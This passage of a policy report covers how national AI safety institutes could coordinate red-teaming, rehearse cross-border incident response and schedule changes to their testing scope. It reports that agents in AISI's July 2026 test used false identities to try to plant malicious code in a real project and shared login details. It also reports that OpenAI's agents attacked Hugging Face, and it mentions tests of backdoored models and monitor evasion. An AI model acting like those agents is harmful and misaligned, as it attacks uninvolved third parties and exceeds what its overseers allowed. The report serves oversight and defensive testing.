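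The cybersecurity tests were also used to examine testing methods, and the report on them includes extra analysis of prompt variations and virtual machine bugs. AISI has since made similar mistakes, in its July 2026 incident and on its hardened cyber range. If one experienced institute makes such mistakes, nine institutes that build their own copies of a test will make more. Having one body build and run the test, as Singapore did for the main fraud and leakage tests, avoids some of this duplication. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, which can show whether a result depends on one team's set-up.

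In April 2026, Britain planned to publish best practice for evaluating models at the national institutes' July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether Britain did so, or whether the institutes' network has agreed to a fourth exercise.

### Singapore's public challenge

A translated task starts from a harm first described in another language, usually English. Singapore tried a different approach in late 2024, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a public red-teaming challenge on cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages. Participants took part in person and online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural AI safety exercise to focus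 on the Asia-Pacific region.

People who live in a country can find problems that a translator might not think to test for, such as a harmless-looking phrase that is insulting there. The challenge also covered bias, which Britain removed from AISI's priorities in 2025, so partners can cover topics that others leave out.

Kennedy and colleagues compare it with an American exercise that Humane Intelligence organised with NIST in the same year. Any US resident over 18 could enrol, and 457 did. They tried, for example, to make a meal-planning system give harmful food advice. Such an exercise brings in a wide range of people, but one country's residents cannot represent the languages and customs of another.

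Several of the authors worked for the organisers, and they describe the challenge's design more fully than its results. They do report that it produced data for new benchmarks. These data may be the challenge's most lasting benefit for a government team, because a permanent body can test each new model for the problems the public found.

### Rehearsing the response to an incident

An exercise can show whether an official in Canberra knows whom to call in San Francisco, which model testing cannot. A good precedent is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, has run since 2010. Each national team defends its own copy of a fictional country's computer networks while a red team attacks them live. A separate group runs the simulation, and judges score the teams on how well they keep services running and handle reporting, legal questions and the press.

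Several parts of this design carry over to AI incidents. Identical networks make comparisons between countries fair. The fictional setting lets governments make mistakes without accusing a real neighbour of an attack. Scoring legal and public communication alongside technical work is also sensible, since lawyers may spend days deciding who can look at the records of an agent that crossed a border in seconds.

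The defenders in Locked Shields know when the exercise will start. An AI rehearsal should instead begin at a time that only the organisers know, preferably at night or during a holiday in at least one country, because AI developers and testers have been slow to notice real incidents. AISI took about three days to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

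Locked Shields also has no AI developer among its players. In a real incident, the developer may hold the only complete record of what the agent did and may be the only one able to stop the agent. The victim may not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face, for example, shut out the last of OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI linked them to its own test. Each player should start with only what it would know in a real incident, so that the victim sees strange traffic and the developer sees nothing wrong.

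Organisers can also run a rehearsal without a live AI attacker by replaying actions from a past incident or having people follow a script. This avoids the containment problems of a real agent and gives every country the same attack. They should record how long it takes to notice the attack, identify the developer, reach someone with the authority to stop the agent, and warn the people affected. If a warning has to pass through six offices and each has a 90% chance of passing it on in time, the warning has only a 53% chance of getting through all six in time. Locked Shields ranks its teams against each other, but countries in an AI rehearsal should share one score because many of the delays will occur between them.

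### Planning an exercise

If Australia, Britain, France and Singapore want to run an exercise together, they first need a threat scenario in which every country has a part. For example, a company in Singapore rents an agent from an American developer. When the agent cannot finish its task, it finds login details that a French supplier left online and uses them to enter an Australian health portal. The countries can use this scenario first in a simulation that tests whether models behave this way, and later to rehearse their response.

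The common protocol then fixes the model version, the prompts and tools, the token limit, the number of runs and the scoring rules, including how to count runs that fail for technical reasons. Different token limits alone can make two countries' results impossible to compare. Before the main test, all the bodies should score the same 50 transcripts. If they disagree on ten, they need to rewrite the scoring rules before collecting any data.

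A second translator can check the translations by turning a sample of the tasks back into English without seeing the originals. Someone should also complete each translated task by hand to make sure the tools work. A rehearsal needs similar checks, because an official on a night shift may have to act on a warning written in a foreign language.

Participants should agree on rules for sharing findings before the exercise produces any. All of them can see the scores and the method, but working attacks and the developer's confidential details should go only to the people who need them to fix or verify something. The hardest case is a flaw in widely used software that one government wants to keep secret so its intelligence agency can exploit it. Each participant should promise to report any software flaw it learns of through the exercise to the software's maintainers within a set time, such as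 two working days. Without that promise, the other participants have good reason to withhold what they find.

Every problem also needs a named person who will fix it by an agreed date. When many bodies take part, each may assume another has told the developer. The developer is responsible for a fault in the model, the supplier for the exposed login details, and a government official for an emergency number that nobody answered. A body from another country can then retest the fix. Seah and colleagues identify the models they tested only by letter. This may have helped the organisers concentrate on method, but it leaves outsiders unable to ask the developers what they have fixed.

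Finally, the participants need to agree on the publication date and outline of their report before the exercise starts. Each should be free to publish its own results if another withdraws. This is a practical concern because CAISI's reports were halted in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who ordered the halt.

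### The American request to test first

Cairncross's office also created the most serious recent obstacle to joint testing in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the official's explanation that these are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

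If this was already the policy, it had not stopped AISI from getting models before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been given Mythos and Fable before their release. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before release too. Either American agencies had gone first each time without causing much delay, or the administration had applied its policy unevenly.

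The request forced the companies to choose between leaving out AISI and risking the White House's displeasure, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report. Anthropic had already offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations, which did not include AISI. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

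The administration describes companies' cooperation as voluntary. In July a White House official denied that the government approves AI releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. But in June the government had blocked two of Anthropic's models, and it restored access only after weeks of negotiation, so companies had good reason not to treat its requests as optional.

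### The case for national priority

The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is reasonable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and American agencies know best which of their own systems need urgent repair.

Each additional tester is also another place from which a model could leak or act outside its limits. American officials could cite AISI's own incident in July 2026. AISI did not announce until 1 October that most of its evaluation work could resume, so there was some reason for caution about sending it a more capable model in September. However, none of the reports on the request mentions the incident as a reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar failures.

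### The case for parallel access

Making AISI wait for American agencies to finish can leave it too little time for a serious test. Suppose a developer allows six weeks for testing before release. If both governments start together, AISI has all six weeks. If American agencies go first and use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows them, AISI has 12 days left, but its full sequence of tests takes at least five weeks.

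The delay would also hold back the larger and better-funded team. Britain and America use much of the same software, so when British testers find a flaw early, American companies can usually fix it too. Because CAISI is restricted in what it may publish, AISI's reports may be the only detailed government findings the public can read on a new American model.

Parallel access has worked before. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each worked with both AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). The companies also have a commercial interest in wide access. When OpenAI delayed some models at the administration's request in June 2026, it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models.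 Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). That argument was about limits on customers' access, so it applies less directly to a government tester.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the executive order and the blocking of Anthropic's models as part of a wider shift, in which governments treat access to advanced AI as a national security question and decide it outside open politics. If every government with a leading developer insisted on going first, an international exercise could not begin until the most cautious of them had finished.

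### The reversal and what could replace the request

The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without angering the White House. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

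His caution seems right, since it is unconfirmed whether the White House has put the reversal in writing, whether American agencies still start first, or whether AISI has now received Mythos 5.1. Britain has also looked for other partners. AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to share research findings and work on good practice, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as countries to work with. These partners can share methods, staff and tests of open-weight models, but they cannot supply the unreleased American models that AISI most needs to see.

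A short, fixed head start would be better than an open-ended request. American agencies could have seven days alone with the version that has no safeguards, which is the most useful for finding flaws in their systems. AISI would then receive it automatically on the eighth day unless the US government gave a written reason for a delay. In the six-week example, this would leave AISI 35 days, just enough for the shortest form of its full sequence. AISI could test the safeguards on the ordinary version from the first day.

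## Deciding when the scope should change

Work on multi-agent systems, supply chains and cross-border incidents draws on the same few testers, so a red-team body needs a way to decide when to add a subject to its scope and when to drop one. AISI's publications since 2024 show how one body has made these decisions.

### How AISI's tests have grown

AISI set out its first testing agenda in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers. The agenda covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse; societal impacts; autonomous systems; and safeguards. AISI chose risks that were both significant and plausible, and for which it had experts or could borrow them. It promised to adapt the list "as necessary", but gave no date or condition for doing so.

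The table lists the main additions since then. AISI rarely explains why it added a test, so the last two columns are inferences from its dates and wording.

| Published | What AISI added | Main driver | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The first agenda | Plan | The founding paper of 2023 had named most of these areas |
| By October 2024 | Hacking tasks for agents | Plan | A progress report in May 2024 named agents as the likely next subject |
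| By October 2024 | Criminal misuse | Staff judgement, then politics | AISI was already working on it when ministers made it a priority in 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | Self-replication | Plan | The February 2024 agenda had promised such tests |
| October 2025 | Poisoned training data | Research opportunity | The work was a partnership with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute |
| By March 2026 | Two cyber ranges | Plan | The research agenda of May 2025 had announced them |
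| July 2026 | The monitors that AI companies run internally | Plan | The same agenda proposed research on how models might defeat monitoring |
| September 2026 | Simulated supply-chain attacks | Incident | AISI's own agents had attempted such an attack in July |
| December 2026 | Results from a hardened cyber range | Capability | AISI built harder ranges after a model completed an earlier one |

AISI had written plans for five of the nine additions before it made them, so it has not simply reacted to events. In a section of AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) headed "What's next? Maybe agents," the institute's chair said that most worries at the time were about models giving out sensitive knowledge, whereas agents might help a criminal act on it. This was good foresight, but the plans named subjects without dates. AISI published its self-replication tests more than a year after promising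 them, and its first cyber range results about ten months after announcing the ranges.

The ranges were soon outdated. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, weeks after AISI published its first results from that range. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI has since built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the well-defended network that GPT-6 Astra took over in every completed run. Help Net Security reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company.

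The July 2026 incident led to a new test faster than any plan did. AISI discovered on 28 July that its agents had tried to plant malicious code in a real project, and by 28 September it had simulated similar attacks, tested three models and published the results. That was quick, but AISI already had a scenario from the incident, and the scenario is often the hardest part of a test to invent.

Political decisions have mostly removed topics from AISI's scope. In its February 2024 agenda, AISI described a bias test in which a model gave career advice to teenagers interested in French and history. The model recommended diplomacy to 93% of teenagers with affluent parents and 13% of teenagers with less affluent parents. A year later, ministers removed bias from the institute's focus.

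The published record is incomplete. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) says the institute cannot publish its full scope because the work is sensitive, and some of the tests in the table probably existed well before AISI wrote about them.

In the United States, a product launch helped widen CAISI's scope. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI had spent more than a year measuring what OpenAI's models could do before it began looking for security flaws in a finished agent product, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025. OpenAI gave CAISI early access and described the exercise as a preliminary step into a new domain. The result was useful, but a body without legal powers can widen its scope only where a developer agrees.

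### The missing timetable

No government appears to have published a scope schedule, a plan for what will enter or leave testing and on what date or condition. An internal or classified one may exist.

AISI's research agenda comes closest. It names six risk domains (cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence) and lists tests that AISI expected to build. But it says only that the list "may change over time" as AISI hears from government, society and the national security agencies about which risks are growing. It does not specify when the next review is due, what result would prompt one, or which tests AISI will drop.

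If a red-team body publishes its schedule, a developer could train its model to pass the coming tests, and a criminal could look for subjects nobody is testing yet. The body can avoid most of this by publishing the subjects and the conditions for adding them while keeping the tasks secret. A public schedule lets a parliament see when the body has fallen behind.

### Fixed dates

If the body reviews its scope on fixed dates, the review happens whether or not anyone is worried. This protects against decisions that stay in force because nobody reopens them, such as AISI's old judgement that its cyber agents could safely have open internet access. Fixed dates also let the finance department reserve money for new tests and let developers prepare the access those tests will need.

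Financial regulators already use recurring attack tests. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test the defences of Britain's most important banks and market operators. Specialists study who is likely to attack a firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires similar tests. Under Article 26, financial firms selected by their supervisors must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, and a supervisor can make the tests more or less frequent depending on the firm's risk. The Act also requires simpler tests of the systems behind a firm's critical functions at least once a year.

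Two features of these schemes would suit an AI body. The test dates are fixed, but the attack is new each time because the testers start from current intelligence. The schemes also combine frequent simple tests with rarer, deeper ones.

The three-year interval used for banks would be too long for AI. A bank's payment system changes slowly, and the bank must take part in testing by law. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI's hacking capability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years.

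The most common problem with fixed review dates is that they are too far apart. The second is that the review becomes a formality. A committee that meets every January can easily approve last year's list of tests with small changes. It would help to require the committee to name at least one test to add and one to retire, or explain in writing why the old list is still right.

Britain could publish a dated review of scope in a report it already produces. DSIT's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is becoming a regular publication. AISI could add a page to each edition listing what has entered and left its scope since the last one.

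### Capability triggers

A capability trigger requires the body to review its scope when a model reaches a measured level. For example, a rule might require the team to start designing a harder cyber range within two weeks if any model completes the current hardest one in half of its attempts. The evidence then leads directly to a decision, without a later argument about how impressive the result was.

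In October 2024, AISI was working on something similar, which it called capability thresholds. It wanted to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold, so that crossing one would prompt action to reduce the risk. Those thresholds concern what a developer or government should do about a dangerous model. Testers could also use the same results, which AISI would have to collect anyway, to decide when to change their own programme.

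The main weakness of a trigger is that it depends on tests that already exist. For example, the longest task in AISI's suite of smaller hacking tasks takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed all six every time, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. A trigger set at 24-hour tasks could never have gone off, because the suite contained none. AISI also couldn't use scores on these tasks to detect that agents had begun to collude, because each agent works alone.

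A trigger must also specify the exact test settings, including the token limit, because raising that limit can increase the measured result several times over. It should apply to new checkpoints of a model as well as to new models.

A government might also be tempted to raise a trigger just before a model reaches it, particularly if the next test is expensive. Publishing the trigger in advance makes this harder to do quietly.

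### Incident triggers

Real incidents are persuasive. A minister who has ignored technical papers about supply chains may fund work on the subject after an agent attacks a hospital's software supplier. An incident also gives testers details they might not have invented, such as the false identities AISI's agent used to win a developer's trust. In its account of the Astra test, quoted by Help Net Security, AISI calls information from past incidents a valuable tool and suggests its method could work on a much larger scale.

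But an incident can prompt a change in scope only after it has happened, or nearly happened, and the testers have heard about it. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company with less to gain from openness might never report such an event. An incident trigger therefore needs a reporting channel and should cover near misses as well as harm. AISI found no lasting damage from its own July incident, but ignoring it for that reason would have been foolish.

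The other danger is preparing only for the last incident. Developers can train their next models to avoid that particular failure, as OpenAI may have done with Astra after the attack on Hugging Face. A body that adds a test after every widely reported event will also fill its programme with tests for past incidents. To limit this, it could require each incident review to propose two tests, one that recreates the event and another that changes an important detail, such as the target or the number of agents.

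An incident in the body's own tests can also reduce its capacity just when it needs more, as AISI's two-month pause did.

### The director's discretion

No list of triggers could have included everything that later mattered. When AISI tested models on Zero Energy, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which Help Net Security reports had not happened on any of AISI's earlier ranges. A good director who reads about that can decide the same afternoon to investigate. The early bet on agents in May 2024 was a similar judgement, made before any model could have set off a sensible numerical trigger.

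Discretion also lets the body respond most quickly to unexpected opportunities. If a developer offers one month of early access to a new kind of product, the body cannot wait for its annual review to add that product to its scope.

This rule typically fails through inaction that nobody has to explain. In October 2024, AISI wrote that it regularly considered whether to change its tests, and no doubt it did. Yet the judgement about internet access was not revised until after the July incident. Directors are busy, and postponing a review rarely has immediate, visible consequences. The rule also depends heavily on one person, which is a problem for a body like CAISI that changed directors several times in 2026. A new director may not know what the last one was worried about.

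Because these rules have different weaknesses, a body should combine them. It could hold a short review every three months, and an extra one within two weeks of a capability or incident trigger. The director could add a pilot test at any time, but would have to publish a reason for refusing one prompted by a trigger.

### The cost of delay

A simple formula shows how much the interval between reviews matters. Let *T* be the number of months in which a capability doubles, *R* the number of months between reviews, and *B* the number of months it takes to build a new test. If a new risk appears just after a review, the body waits *R* months for the next one and then *B* months for the test. Over that time, the capability grows by a factor of

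2^((R + B)/T)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With a review every 12 months and a six-month build, the calculation is

2^((12 + 6)/4.7) = 2^3.83 ≈ 14

So if models could complete one-hour tasks when the risk appeared, they could complete 14-hour tasks by the time the test was ready. This is the worst case for that timetable. If the risk appeared halfway between two reviews, the factor would be about 6 rather than 14. The formula measures task length, and a model that can do tasks 14 times as long is not necessarily 14 times as dangerous.

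The answer depends heavily on *T*, and estimates of it differ. AISI's figure in November 2025 was 8 months. Leaving out any one model from the February data changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured the length of task that models complete half the time, so its figure is not strictly comparable with AISI's.

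| Estimate of *T* | Yearly review, six-month build | Quarterly review, six-month build | Quarterly review, two-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 4.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 8.9 times | 3.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 14 times | 3.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.1 months (AISI's low estimate) | 21 times | 4.6 times | 2.3 times |

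An official who planned a yearly review in November 2025 would have expected about fivefold growth before a new test was ready. Three months later, the same plan implied 14-fold growth. Even that may be too low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. AISI did not know whether these models marked a faster trend or a single jump, and it says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. A body should recalculate *T* at every review.

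It should also avoid using a cyber figure for every subject. Nobody has shown that the ability to help with a biological weapon, or the tendency of agents to collude, grows at the same rate as the length of hacking tasks. For those subjects the formula is still a useful warning about long review cycles, but any number it produces is a guess.

With *T* at 4.7 months, each month of delay adds about 16% to the growth, whether the body spends it waiting for a meeting or building software. Meeting more often takes much less work than building software faster. Going from yearly to quarterly reviews cuts the growth factor from 14 to 3.8 and takes a few days of staff time a year. After that, most of the delay comes from building the software.

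### Building a test that lasts

AISI's Zero Energy range shows how hard it is to design tests that new models can't soon solve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

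On the February trend, capability would only about double during a five-month build, so the delay alone doesn't explain the surprise. Capability may have grown faster than the trend. The range was also easier than AISI intended because of the configuration mistake, and it had no human defenders. AISI may also have misjudged how hard the task was. The published results don't show how much each factor contributed.

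A team can use the same formula to decide how difficult a new test should be. If the test takes *B* months to build and should stay useful for *L* months afterwards, it has to be harder than what models can do today by a factor of 2^((B + L)/T). For a five-month build and a year of use, with *T* at 4.7 months:

2^((5 + 12)/4.7) = 2^3.62 ≈ 12

If the best models can reliably complete two-hour tasks when work on a new test begins, the test should contain tasks that take an expert about 24 hours. Most teams would naturally build a test that is only slightly too hard for current models, and it would be out of date within months.

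Such long tasks are expensive to prepare. A human expert has to spend three working days on each one to establish how long it takes, and one expert is not enough because people work at different speeds. AISI had few human timings for its six longest tasks. It could reduce the cost by timing experts on sections of a long task, though this might miss the difficulty of putting the sections together.

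The formula can also set a capability trigger for starting work on a replacement test suite. If the team checks its results monthly and needs five months to build the replacement, capability may grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, before the new suite is ready. For a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours, work on the next one should therefore start when models can reliably complete five-hour tasks. Waiting until they can complete the 12-hour task would leave the body without a working measure for about half a year.

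### A sample schedule

The schedule below is an example for a body with 60 technical staff. No government uses it, and every number in it is debatable.

Each stage starts when its entry condition occurs or the stated month arrives, whichever comes first. The exit test checks whether the team can do the work, and the next stage gets its full staff only if the team passes.

| Stage | Entry condition | Required access | Staff | Exit test | When to retire old tests |
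|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single models | Two developers sign access agreements; month 0 | The release version, a version without safeguards, and time to retest fixes | 30 | The team finishes a full campaign in 30 days, and colleagues who did not take part reproduce the main result | Two successive leading models pass more than 95% of the tasks at the low token limit |
| 2. Multi-agent systems | A major developer sells a product whose agents work together, or separately tested agents cooperate; month 9 | Timed logs of every action, high usage limits, and permission to mix developers' models | 12 | The team detects a hidden message channel that colleagues have planted in a simulation | The product that the test imitates is no longer in wide use |
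| 3. Supply chains | An agent attempts an unrequested attack on outside software, or a public agency plans to use a model for sensitive work; month 15 | Training records, a copy of the data pipeline, and the agency's typical documents | 10 | The team finds at least nine of ten backdoored models in a blind set of 20 | Developers have seen the planted flaws, or the test has appeared in public |
| 4. Cross-border exercises | An AI incident involves a developer and a victim in different countries; month 21 | Agreements with partner bodies, and emergency contacts at the developers | 8 | In an unannounced rehearsal, a warning reaches someone who can stop the agent within four hours | The participants have used the scenario twice |

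The exit tests assess the testers' competence because a body's progress should not depend on whether models are safe. If the second stage could begin only after a model had passed every test in the first, a run of dangerous models would keep the team testing single models indefinitely.

The scheduled months are a backup in case the conditions for changing the scope fail to prompt a change. Without them, a team that had never tested groups of agents might wait years for an incident that its existing tests could not detect. A scheduled month also gives the finance department a date to plan for.

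A red-team body should retire a test by running it less often, not by deleting it. Once the leading models pass nearly every task, running the whole suite on each new one produces little information, and a body that keeps every test in regular use will eventually have no staff left to build new ones. But open-weight models reach similar levels some months later, and the old test shows when they do. The team could keep the software working and run a small sample of tasks on leading models once a year to preserve the comparison with earlier years.

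A test that appears in public needs quicker treatment, because later models may have trained on it.

The schedule also commits the government to spending money. If the body has only 30 staff, every stage should be smaller, but their ranking by size should stay the same. The government should also say publicly which subjects will have only two or three people, which is more honest than announcing four programmes and funding one.

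### Testing the order itself

By December 2026, every entry condition in the sample schedule had occurred. Companies were selling multi-agent products, AISI's agents had left login details for one another and attempted a supply-chain attack, and an American company's agent had broken into an Australian health data portal. A body founded today under these rules would have to start all four stages at once, which raises the question of whether stages make sense.

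One argument for them is that the skills build on each other. A team must test agents individually before it can tell whether they behave worse as a group. It also needs practice in containing one agent before it releases 20 into the same network. Even AISI, which had more experience than almost any other government body, lost control of a routine test.

Adding subjects in stages also protects the budget. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported that the institute's first test suites had taken thousands of hours to build, at a time when it was testing individual models. A small body that divided its staff equally among four subjects might end up with four unfinished simulations and no reliable measurement, and a sceptical treasury could reasonably question the spending.

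Developers also need time to prepare. A company can give testers a login to a model within days, but it may take a year to agree on who can inspect its training data and how to protect the trade secrets in it. If the government announces in January that supply-chain tests will begin the following spring, the company has no excuse for being unprepared.

The argument against stages is that the threats did not arrive in this order. In AISI's July incident, agents that were supposed to be separate passed information to each other, and one tried to reach its target through someone else's software. The people it approached had no connection with the test and could have lived anywhere. A body working through the stages would have examined each part of that incident in a different year.

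Under the formula, waiting also has a serious drawback. If *T* is 4.7 months, cyber capability grows about 22-fold in the 21 months before the last stage must begin. The people running the first cross-border exercise would then discover problems they could have found much earlier with a telephone list and a simple script.

Small pilots would quickly show which kinds of access are missing. If a team asks for training records in its first month and is refused, it can report the refusal to ministers. Under the staged plan, it would not ask until the second year.

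Pilots produce little evidence. A few dozen runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of several per cent, but an official under pressure may still present them as reassurance. Pilots also tend to continue because nobody wants to end them. Each should have a closing date, perhaps after six months, when the body must decide whether to expand or stop it.

The argument for stages applies much more to full programmes than to pilots. Only two parts of the order seem strictly necessary. The body needs working containment before it runs any capable agent, and it needs results for single agents before it can interpret results for groups. The sample schedule puts cross-border work last, but that work could begin first with a rehearsal in which people follow a script, since this requires neither containment nor single-agent results. Negotiations over training data should also start immediately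 because they will take the longest.

The better plan is to start small pilots in all the subjects and expand them in stages. In a body of 60 people, 42 could work on single models while three teams of six ran the pilots. The body would then use the entry conditions and months in the sample schedule to decide when to turn a pilot into a full programme, and the exit tests to check whether it is ready for the next expansion.

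On the evidence available in December 2026, the supply-chain pilot should expand first, starting with tests of whether agents attack other people's software. AISI has already seen GPT-6 Astra do this in simulation, and the tests require little new access. The same simulation could later run several agents at once, so the multi-agent team could use it instead of building another network.
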